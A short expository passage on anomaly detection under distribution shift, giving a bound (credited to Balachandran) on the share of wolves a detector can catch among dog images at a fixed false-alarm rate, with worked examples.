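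Some of that loss is unavoidable. Suppose that unusual-looking dogs become more common, perhaps because of fog. Alternatively, suppose that the dogs stay the same, but 5% of the inputs are now wolves that get the same scores as the most unusual tenth of dogs. The two streams of scores can be identical. Balachandran proves that a detector that keeps false alarms to a share α in the first case can catch at most

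α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the wolves in the second, where π is the share of wolves. With α = 10% and π = 5%, the limit is 69%, and if half of the inputs are wolves it is 18%. Labels for part of the stream would show which case applies. In the second case, the detector could then catch all of the wolves and still keep false alarms at 10%.
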